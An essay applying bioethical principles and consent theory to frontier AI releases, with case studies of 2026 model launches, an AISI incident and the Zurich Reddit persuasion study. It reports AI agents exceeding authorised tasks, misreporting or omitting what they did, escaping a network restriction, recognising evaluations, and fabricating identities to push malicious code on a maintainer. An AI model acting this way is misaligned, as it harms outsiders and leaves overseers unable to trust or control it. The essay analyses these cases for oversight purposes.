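1. Nobody may do anything that threatens serious harm until they have shown that it is safe.
2. Releasing more capable AI threatens serious harm, and nobody can show that it is safe.
3. Holding it back also threatens serious harm, because people may die of diseases that it would have helped to cure, and nobody can show that this is safe either.
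4. So nobody may release the AI and nobody may hold it back, although these are the only options.

Sunstein calls the principle "incoherent" because its supporters favour regulation by default without asking what harm the regulation itself might do. He also calls it hopelessly vague.

A defender could reject the third step by saying that the principle applies only to actions, not omissions. But, as noted earlier, a government acts when it bans someone else's product. It seems better to restrict the first step to irreversible harm on a very large scale. A cure delayed by a year comes too late for the people who died waiting, but it can still help later patients, whereas extinction would leave no one to help. With this restriction, the principle no longer blocks ordinary new technology but still favours holding back AI that might cause extinction.

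Even the restricted version fails if holding back could also lead to extinction, for instance because people would lack the technology to stop an engineered plague. Both options then have the same worst case, so decision-makers have to compare probabilities. Sunstein himself counts cases with large benefits, unknown probabilities and a catastrophic worst outcome among the most difficult.

He also suspects that people like the principle because they mind losses more than they value equal gains, and because they trust whatever seems natural. He may well be right, but that explains why the principle appeals to people without showing that the principle is wrong. People who expect to profit from a product have biases too, such as the tendency, mentioned in Ethics Unwrapped, to give more weight to what is immediate than to what is distant or hypothetical.

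In early 2025, the project concluded that the principle would probably not help much with AI, partly because experts disagreed so strongly that the evidence might not be good enough to trigger it. That judgement is now out of date for computer attacks, because in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The judgement still seems fair for human extinction, since nobody has comparable evidence about how likely it is.

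### The argument that delay also kills

If an AI system would help researchers find a cure a year sooner, beneficence requires counting that year's deaths from the disease as a reason not to wait. Doctors know this argument well because dying patients often ask for drugs that are still in trials.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) applies cost-benefit reasoning to whether people should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence, defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop many foreseeable technologies quickly. These include ways to eliminate ageing and disease, which would make a year's delay extremely harmful, but also advanced weapons. Since a superintelligence might become unstoppable, he thought it crucial that its designers give it human-friendly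 motivations.

On balance he favoured building superintelligence soon, but with great care. His reason had less to do with cures than with other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology. Superintelligence could help people deal with those weapons if it came first, but if it came later, humanity would have to survive the weapons and then face the risk from superintelligence as well. A supporter of faster progress can therefore appeal to non-maleficence as well as beneficence, provided that delay would leave people exposed to some other catastrophe.

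The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the case for faster progress depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end. Let v(t) be how well things go for humanity in year t, and suppose that humanity's last year is T. Speeding up progress by one year means that each year goes as well as the following year would otherwise have gone. If humanity still ends in year T, people skip a year at today's level and get an extra year at the highest level:

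change = v(T + 1) − v(1)

But if progress itself causes the end, for example because people eventually invent something that kills them, then the end comes a year earlier as well. Humanity loses a year at today's level and gets nothing in exchange:

change = −v(1)

Suppose today's level is 1 and the final level is 10. Then the same acceleration is worth 9 in the first case and −1 in the second. An asteroid strike is an example of the first case, since its date doesn't depend on technology. A catastrophe caused by AI looks much more like the second. Ord's argument is about humanity's whole history, though, and someone with a fatal illness today may reasonably care more about the next ten years.

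There are also more ordinary reasons to doubt the claim that delay kills. One is that a system released sooner may not help. In a collection of conference abstracts from the Center for the Study of Bioethics, Beatriz Desanti de Oliveira and Robert Vandersluis recall that developers produced numerous AI algorithms for doctors during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that these later turned out to be biased, unfair, unsafe or ineffective. They nevertheless think that using a substandard algorithm may sometimes be right when doctors have no established treatment to follow. Another reason is that delaying a dangerous system delays a cure only if finding the cure requires that system. If a narrower program could find it just as quickly, a developer can release that program and delay the dangerous one.

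### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose delaying an AI system by one year would lose 2 million lives the system would have saved, but would reduce the chance of all 8 billion people being killed from 3% to 2.5%.

The cost of the delay is 2 million lives. The expected benefit is

(0.03 − 0.025) × 8,000,000,000 = 40,000,000 lives

So by this calculation delay is better, by a factor of twenty. The break-even point is the reduction in risk at which the two sides are equal:

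2,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00025

A year's delay does more good than harm if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000.

The answer changes easily when the assumptions do.

| Invented assumptions | Lives given up | Expected lives saved by lower risk | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 million | 40 million | Delay |
| Delay lowers the risk by only 0.02 points | 2 million | 1.6 million | No delay |
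| The system would have saved 50 million people | 50 million | 40 million | No delay |
| Delay raises the risk by 0.5 points | 2 million | −40 million | No delay |

The third row is for readers who take Bostrom's hope of ending ageing and disease literally. It uses a figure of 50 million, which is most of the people who die in a year, and the break-even reduction rises to 0.625 percentage points.

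The calculation doesn't support waiting forever, either. Suppose that each year of delay removes half as much risk as the year before: 0.5 percentage points, then 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625, 0.03125 and 0.015625. Each of the first five years is worth at least 2 million lives, but the sixth is worth fewer.

What does principlism add to this? The calculation treats all the lives alike, but the company would allow the 2 million deaths and would risk causing the 8 billion. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, the case for delay is stronger than the factor of twenty suggests. On the other hand, the sick people who would die waiting bear nearly all the cost of the delay. Beneficence doesn't stop applying to them once non-maleficence has won. It still supports giving them whatever help doesn't depend on the dangerous system, which would also reduce the 2 million. A calculation that compares only "release"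 and "delay" makes it easy to miss options like this. (It also omits people who aren't born yet, and including them would strengthen the case for preventing extinction.)

In 97% of cases there is no catastrophe whether or not the company waits, and in 2.5% there is one regardless. The delay saves everyone in the remaining 0.5%. So 199 times out of 200, the delay leads to deaths without preventing a catastrophe. That doesn't make the delay a mistake, just as a fire escape isn't a mistake if it is never used, but anyone who proposes such a delay should expect to look foolish afterwards.

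The main weakness is the probabilities. Nobody can count past extinctions to estimate the risk, and people who can't tell whether it is 0.1% or 20% certainly can't measure a change of half a point. You might think this doesn't matter because the break-even reduction is so small. But a delay could also raise the risk, say by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Let p be the probability that delay lowers the risk by half a point and q the probability that it raises the risk by the same amount. Delay is worth its cost only if

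(p − q) × 40,000,000 > 2,000,000

which means that p has to exceed q by more than 5 percentage points. Someone who puts the probabilities at 55% and 45% should wait, while someone who says 52% and 48% should not. Nobody can defend a guess about the behaviour of rival companies that precisely, and with so much at stake people will be tempted to choose the guess that gives them the answer they wanted.

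The calculation still helps identify what people disagree about. Someone who opposes the delay in the starting example has to think that the benefits are much larger than 2 million lives, that the delay would do almost nothing to reduce the risk, or that expected deaths are the wrong thing to count.

### OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a real version of this choice in August and September 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules first published in 2023, sets a "Critical" threshold for skill in computer attacks. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

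On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. This was a fairly strong form of precaution, because OpenAI acted without waiting for proof of the danger.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the company's latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence about how its models behave. It admitted that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added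 roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and said it would release the model anyway, with limits. Most users would get a version that refuses advanced requests for help with computer attacks. A small group of testers would get the advanced abilities first, then defenders in an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

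In the language of bioethics, OpenAI specified both principles. "Do no harm" became something like "don't help unvetted people attack protected systems", and "do good" became "give defenders the dangerous part of the model when doing so is safe enough, and give everyone the rest". This removes much of the conflict between the principles, as specification did in the Jehovah's Witness case, but not all of it. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including defensive security work and tasks unrelated to security. These interruptions would harm a hospital if its staff couldn't get help finding a flaw in time.

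Whether OpenAI did enough to prevent harm is harder to judge. In its tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with attacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This isn't an estimate of how often attackers succeed, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other safeguards that detect misuse. But because attackers can retry, the refusal rate alone can't justify the release.

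The evidence about how Astra behaves when nobody is misusing it is mixed. OpenAI gave the models very hard security tasks along with "honeypots", tempting targets they weren't supposed to attack. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests where it was told to develop attacks, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in a simulation. A model can apparently learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target without becoming safer in general.

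The strong precautionary principle would probably have blocked the release. When OpenAI said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", it judged the remaining risk acceptable but did not demonstrate that the model was safe. The weak principle would have allowed the release as long as OpenAI had taken the protective measures that were worth their cost, but OpenAI judged those costs itself.

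### The model OpenAI held back, and the one it released instead

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking back, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint, part of the trade-off was that OpenAI had also made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. A more persistent assistant is more useful, but it may also be more likely to keep going when it should stop and ask.

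This is an easier case than the release of GPT-6 Astra. A model that misreports its own actions makes it harder for people to notice other harms, so non-maleficence counts heavily against releasing it. Beneficence counts only weakly in favour, because customers could still use the existing version. Delaying an update deprives them only of the improvements, which is usually a much smaller loss than having no model at all. So the decision is only modest evidence of how much OpenAI would give up for safety. The delays in August are better evidence, because OpenAI said they were expensive.

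Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* also quotes Jain as saying that the company wants development to be safe everywhere but has "an extremely high bar" for models that it ships to users. A higher bar for shipped models makes sense if users are the people most at risk, as patients are in medicine, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing and its victim was an outside company. Non-maleficence is owed to everyone, so a dangerous experiment needs to meet as high a standard as a dangerous product if it can do as much damage to outsiders.

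OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after it announced the shelving. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the new model is Critical for computer attacks too. In one internal test on recent browser flaws, it ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave up more of the benefit in this area to reduce the risk of harm. It tightened its default restrictions, acknowledged that this limits some legitimate research, and said that the new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for the security work it allows.

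It is less clear whether OpenAI kept the same standard for honesty. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The new fault may be milder, and OpenAI says it is investigating the causes. But without a published limit for such omissions, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI lowered its standard to release the model. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to wait. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic, a rival, was due to go public.

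### How clinical trials handle the same problem

Medicine has a routine for testing drugs that may either help or harm people. Researchers usually give a new drug to a few dozen people first, mainly to find a safe dose. Then they try it on a larger group, often a few hundred, and finally compare it with existing treatment in a group that may include thousands. Before a large trial starts, they usually write stopping rules, which specify the results that would make them end it early. An independent committee often examines the data during the trial, so that the company hoping to sell the drug doesn't decide alone whether to continue.

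OpenAI staged its release too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a first-day release to a limited set of organisations, with access for paying ChatGPT users planned "over the coming days". That gap is much too short for the first group to find more than the problems that appear quickly. The staged access to Astra's advanced security abilities looks more like a trial, because defenders get them only after a small group has tested them.

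The closest thing to a stopping rule is in the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August. If the monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Two strengths of this rule are that OpenAI wrote it in advance and that it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as the strong precautionary principle would.

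An incident soon afterwards may have tested the rule. On 20 September, according to Mint, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the rule required a much faster response.

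OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It now trains these models without access to the live internet. Researchers who halt a trial because of an unexpected injury similarly find the cause, change the procedure and start again. But a trial's independent committee can recommend against restarting, whereas OpenAI made the decision itself.

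Trials can also stop early when a drug works so well that it would be wrong to withhold it from the comparison group. This rule protects beneficence, and AI developers could use an equivalent. OpenAI says it will keep adjusting its safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but a stopping rule for benefit would specify in advance what evidence would oblige it to give more defenders access. Without such a rule, developers might keep restrictions after the danger has passed or drop them as soon as a competitor releases something better.

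The bioethicist Arthur Caplan thinks research ethics should change in the face of existential risks. In his abstract for the Center for the Study of Bioethics, he argues that research subjects should have the right to take greater risks, including in challenge studies, where researchers deliberately infect volunteers. That may be right for volunteers who know what could happen to them, but it doesn't support experiments whose risks fall mainly on people who never volunteered. For AI, the argument would justify letting willing companies test a model against their own networks, but not releasing the model where it could reach anyone else's.

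The most serious limit of the comparison is statistical. If researchers observe no cases of some harm in n independent trials, they can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. So if a model attacks no forbidden targets in 100 tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 4,000, the break-even figure from the worked example, a developer would need about 12,000 tests without a catastrophic failure, all realistic enough that one could have occurred. A drug company can approach that number by monitoring patients after the drug goes on sale and withdrawing it if too many are hurt, but nobody can do that with a harm that might kill everyone the first time it happens.

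The tests also have to resemble real use. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when people were evaluating it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even 12,000 clean results are weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Drug trials have other problems, but the liver does not process a drug differently because the patient is in a trial.

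## Autonomy and consent when a risk falls on everyone

Volunteers in a drug trial consent before researchers give them anything. Nobody has asked the public to consent to the risks of advanced AI, although a catastrophe would also harm people who never used it. Whether this wrongs the public depends on what consent is for and whether anything can replace it when a risk falls on everyone.

### What valid consent requires

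The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats consent as something that makes medical intervention legitimate. Its absence can help to establish negligence, or battery and assault, so a surgeon can wrong a patient by operating without permission even if the operation succeeds. Valid consent has five elements:

- Competence: the person is able to make this kind of decision.
- Disclosure: someone has told her what is proposed, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are.
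- Understanding: she has grasped what they told her.
- Voluntariness: nobody is forcing or manipulating her.
- Authorisation: she actually gives permission, which is more than failing to object.

Suppose a company wanted the whole world's consent to build a system with a small risk of catastrophe. Most adults are competent to answer, but more than two billion people are children, and people who aren't born yet can't answer at all.

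A company can disclose its test results, but not a danger that nobody has thought of. Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that the information a rational person would need sometimes doesn't exist for a new technology, whereas medical researchers usually know at least the possible effects. This gap doesn't rule out valid consent, because the first volunteers to take a new drug can validly accept that it may harm them in unforeseen ways, and a company can likewise disclose that it doesn't know all the dangers.

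Understanding is harder when experts disagree about what the tests mean. In a conference abstract for the Center for the Study of Bioethics, Mary Lou Gaeta suggests that people should get more explanation and oversight as a medical AI system becomes more autonomous and risky. That could help a patient whose doctor uses such a system, but it depends on there being a particular patient to explain things to.

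Voluntariness and authorisation are the conditions of consent that are most clearly unmet. A patient can avoid an operation by refusing it, but someone who refuses the risk of an AI catastrophe is still as exposed to it as everyone else. Even if the company sent an honest leaflet to every household on Earth, it would be telling people about the risk without asking their permission.

### The argument that frontier AI wrongs everyone

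The complaint about consent can be set out as an argument:

1. Imposing a serious risk on people without their consent wrongs them.
2. Companies that develop frontier AI impose a serious risk on everyone.
3. Most people have not consented to this risk.
4. So these companies wrong most people, even if no catastrophe ever happens.

The first premise is too strong as it stands. Chemical plants and airliners endanger people who live nearby or under the flight path, and their operators don't collect a signature from each of them. Van de Poel, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, points out that requiring everyone's consent would give each affected person a veto, however large the benefits to society. With 8 billion people, the veto would be close to a ban. If one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals. For an even chance that nobody refuses, each person's probability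 r of refusing has to satisfy

(1 − r)^8,000,000,000 = 0.5

if people decide independently, which makes r about 1 in 11.5 billion. People don't agree that reliably about anything.

A healthy person may refuse to join a medical trial that would save thousands of lives, and researchers must accept her refusal, but the trial can go ahead with other people. Where a risk is collective, the only way to honour one person's refusal is to stop the project for everybody, including those who want it. Gillon's definition of respect for autonomy does not support such a veto, because it requires equal respect for the autonomy of everyone affected.

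The objection defeats the requirement of unanimous consent, but it doesn't show that companies may impose any risk they like. People accept the chemical plant partly because a public authority licensed it, can inspect it and can close it. A more careful first premise would be that imposing a serious risk on people wrongs them unless they have consented or a legitimate procedure has authorised the risk on their behalf. The third premise would then have to be that neither has happened for frontier AI.

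People who think the chance of catastrophe is negligible will reject the second premise, and because nobody can measure that chance, they have no compelling reason to accept the argument. Another reply is that AI will lower other risks by more than it adds, leaving people safer overall. Even if true, this doesn't answer the complaint about consent, just as a successful operation doesn't excuse a surgeon who never asked the patient's permission. But it does make the complaint less urgent, since few people would be as angry with that surgeon as with one who had left them worse off.

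As for the third premise, the hundreds of millions of people who have accepted an AI system's terms of service did not thereby give its developer permission to endanger their neighbours, and they probably weren't thinking about catastrophe when they agreed. A better case for authorisation is that elected legislatures have considered AI and allowed it. The EU's AI Act regulates AI products without banning frontier development, which one could call a decision by Europeans' representatives to accept the remaining risk. However, the Act exempts research, so it is doubtful that legislators weighed the dangers of that research and approved them. Those representatives also had no mandate from people outside Europe, such as those in Nigeria or Indonesia.

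The revised argument is therefore fairly strong for anyone who accepts that the risk is serious. To stop wronging people, companies would need authorisation from a legitimate procedure rather than everyone's individual consent, though it isn't obvious what that procedure would be.

### Consent by proxy and hypothetical consent

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, proposed a form of consent for cases where engineers can't identify everybody at risk. According to van de Poel, it requires that the information a rational person would need be widely shared in understandable form. It also requires that a group representing many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk consent on their behalf.

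Van de Poel finds it unclear whether the group has to be unanimous. If it does, each member has a veto, and the original problem recurs on a smaller scale. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent, though he thinks it may be a good way of respecting autonomy in its own right. With AI, the group is also hard to choose, because nearly everyone is at risk from a global catastrophe but their interests differ greatly. A software investor and a farmer without electricity could both die in one, but only the investor is likely to get rich if all goes well.

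Hypothetical consent avoids the need to ask anyone. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious stranger, on the grounds that a reasonable person would agree. That is defensible because the patient can't answer, waiting could kill her, and the doctors are acting for her benefit. An AI company is in a different position because the people it puts at risk can answer, it can usually wait, and it hopes to make money.

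There is also no single answer that every rational person would give. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has a 3% chance of killing everyone within ten years but otherwise halves each person's risk of dying from other causes. A patient with an 80% risk of dying in that time would face

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.40 = 0.418

or about 42%, which is a large improvement. A healthy 20-year-old whose risk was 1% would face

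0.03 + 0.97 × 0.005 ≈ 0.035

or 3.5%. The patient should say yes and the 20-year-old should say no, if each cares only about surviving the decade, although neither has made a mistake.

One way to get a single answer is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know which of the two they were. They would accept the system if more than about 6% of people were in the patient's position, because the average risk of death would then fall. But this is just the calculation of expected deaths from the previous section. It may be the right way to decide, but calling it consent adds nothing, because no individual's will affects the result.

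### A new technology as a social experiment

Van de Poel thinks it is a mistake to start by looking for a version of informed consent. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience using it to judge its risks and benefits. Introducing such a technology is then an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one. He matched the articles of three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule) to the four bioethical principles and rewrote the requirements as sixteen conditions for technology.

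| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Non-maleficence (1–7) | Try other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine society's resilience |
| Beneficence (8–9) | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect for autonomy (10–13) | Inform the people affected; get approval from democratically legitimised bodies; let those affected influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
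| Justice (14–16) | Protect the vulnerable or make sure they gain; distribute hazards and benefits fairly; keep harm reversible or, if that is impossible, compensate for it |

In medicine, a patient's signed consent serves several functions, which van de Poel divides among separate conditions on autonomy. Democratic approval replaces individual authorisation. Since a majority could use it to sacrifice a few people for the common good, he adds conditions on influence, withdrawal and justice to protect those few. All sixteen conditions are prima facie duties, and he doesn't intend them as a checklist.

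This is more useful than asking whether "the public" has consented, because people can check many of the conditions separately. Companies partly meet the condition on information, since they tell the public something about what their models can do. Approval is patchy, for the reasons that apply to the AI Act. People outside the companies have little influence over when a training run starts or stops.

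Catastrophic risk makes it impossible to meet van de Poel's condition that people can withdraw from an experiment. Anyone can decline to use a chatbot, and the neighbour of a nuclear plant can move away, though with difficulty, but nobody can move away from a danger to the whole planet. This doesn't necessarily mean that frontier AI is forbidden, since van de Poel allows conditions to be set aside. But if people can't leave an experiment, their protection depends much more on someone having the power to stop it and being accountable to them.

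The framework also relies on learning from mistakes. Van de Poel prefers gradual introduction to prediction, partly because he thinks prediction draws attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed the planet. Gradual introduction, like staged drug trials, fails when the first accident could kill everyone, leaving nobody to compensate. For catastrophic AI, the framework has to rely mainly on its conditions about learning by other means first and containing the risk.

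### Greater risks for willing subjects

Arthur Caplan would instead change research ethics by giving subjects the right to take greater risks. His proposal, which came up in connection with drug trials, appears in a 2026 conference abstract for the Center for the Study of Bioethics and is not a worked-out theory. He traces today's rules to past abuses, including the cancer studies at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in the United States. He thinks this "protectionist" framework, which tolerates very little risk to individuals, needs reform now that people have identified existential risks.

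Letting informed volunteers accept more danger respects their autonomy, but Caplan also wants research ethics to give more weight to long-run benefits and harms to groups and future generations. This part of the proposal is riskier because almost any experiment on an unwilling person could look worthwhile if humanity's survival is at stake, and the abstract doesn't set a limit. A defender of Caplan could reconcile the two parts by saying that benefits to the group can justify inviting people to take a larger risk but can never replace their agreement. Researchers at the University of Zurich who studied AI persuasion did not get that agreement from their subjects.

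### The persuasion experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies they find convincing. From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich researchers used AI-run accounts to join in without telling anyone. According to The Decoder, the bots wrote 1,783 comments.

The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the treatment, which they assigned to posts at random. They replied to 1,061 posts and analyzed the 478 that were not later deleted.

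| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI that also had a personal profile of the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI trained on earlier successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users (baseline) | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI replies did three to six times as well as the human ones. The researchers say the best results approach thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI. That is a stretch, because a delta shows that someone on a forum for changing one's mind found a comment persuasive, not that the change lasted. The profiles are a bigger ethical problem. Another AI system guessed each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. This was the most intrusive part of the study, and replies based on the profiles did barely better than replies without them, though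 the researchers couldn't have known that beforehand.

Some of the bots also claimed false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions to the profiling system falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Presumably the researchers included this because they expected the system to refuse the task if the users had not consented.

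When the forum's moderators found out, the researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments but said the topic's importance to society justified it. They also said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm.

Bioethicists have a test for this kind of defence. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst of the University of Geneva says that researchers may sometimes proceed without consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method would answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They must also tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

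The strongest argument for the study is the value of the knowledge, since people who want to manipulate voters won't ask permission either. The study is harder to defend on risk. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably took it out of the low-risk category. The researchers may also have had other methods. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on unsuspecting users, although that can't show how people respond in a live argument. The researchers could also have recruited users who agreed to meet some disguised bots over the following months without knowing when. Those users would have been more suspicious than usual, which would have made the results less realistic, but they would have consented to the deception.

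The university's review was weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. They wrote that the ethics committee had approved the study. Swissinfo reports that the committee saw it in April 2024 as one of four planned tests, the only one using bots, and called it "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

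### Communities that decide together

Hurst also thinks the researchers needed the moderators' permission. Research in a community requires the agreement of its authority, a rule that began with rural communities and also applies to schools. The moderators didn't object to research in general, since Retraction Watch notes that they had a list of studies the forum had taken part in.

This resembles the philosophical idea of relational autonomy. On this view, people decide as members of families and communities, and respecting them includes respecting those relationships. The Chinese clinic that tells the family first about a terminal cancer relies on a strong version, in which the family may decide for the patient. In a weaker version, relatives and neighbours help a person work out what she wants, but she makes the decision.

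The relational view explains a harm that individual consent doesn't address. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, worried that users would no longer trust that they were arguing with people. That loss of trust would harm even users who never met a bot, and they couldn't have prevented it by refusing to take part.

For risks to everyone, the relational view makes a collective decision look less like a poor copy of individual consent. A village that decides together whether to allow a dam is exercising autonomy of a kind. But under the strong version of this view, whoever speaks for the community may silence some of its members. Van de Poel has the same worry about majorities, and his answer still seems right that the community's agreement should be required in addition to protections for individuals. It is also much easier to find the authority for a forum than for humanity. Some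 people require "broad societal consensus" before anyone edits heritable human genes, and a 2025 statement demanded public support before anyone builds superintelligence. Such proposals leave open who would declare that the agreement exists.

### The software maintainer who never joined a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, accidentally involved strangers in its research. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which AI agents from seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

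In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs (21%) that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 (3%) that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but these percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often agents take such actions. Most of the actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

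In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer, who reviews proposed changes, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They found no evidence that the behaviour caused real-world harm. AISI then helped the hosting platform, GitHub, remove what the agent had left and notify the users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted others who were affected.

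Much like the Reddit users, the maintainer was arguing with a machine that pretended to be several people. The moral difference is that the Zurich researchers planned their deception, while AISI never meant the agent to contact anyone. AISI still bears some blame because it chose to connect the agent to the open internet. It admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, which led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits, although agents also misbehaved in some runs that were set up correctly.

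This is a small, well-documented example of the second premise of the consent argument. People developing and testing frontier AI exposed outsiders to a risk without asking them. AISI couldn't have asked them, because it didn't know whom the agent would approach. AISI is part of an elected government's science department, but that democratic legitimacy didn't protect the maintainer.

Containment would have protected the maintainer. If researchers can't identify the people at risk well enough to ask for their consent, they can often still keep the experiment away from them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during the tests and reassessed their design. By 1 October, the institute was able to resume most testing.

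A follow-up investigation suggests that researchers can't leave this protection to the model's own judgement. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if investigators asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies.

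### Who decides what to hand over

AISI's staff gave the agent a puzzle and let it use the internet to download tools. They never decided to let it deal with strangers on their behalf. This is a failure of autonomy as Floridi and Cowls define it, where humans choose which decisions to delegate to machines and can take those decisions back.

That kind of autonomy is different from a person's control over her own life, and each can exist without the other. Suppose every bank freely lets an AI system manage its lending, and every customer freely accepts. After ten years the banks may have no staff who could do the work, and no bank can afford to switch its system off while its rivals keep theirs. Society has then lost the power to reverse these voluntary delegations without ever deciding to give it up. Van de Poel's condition against lock-in addresses this danger. He takes it from David Collingridge's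 control dilemma, in which people can't see a technology's effects while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they can, it may be too entrenched to change.

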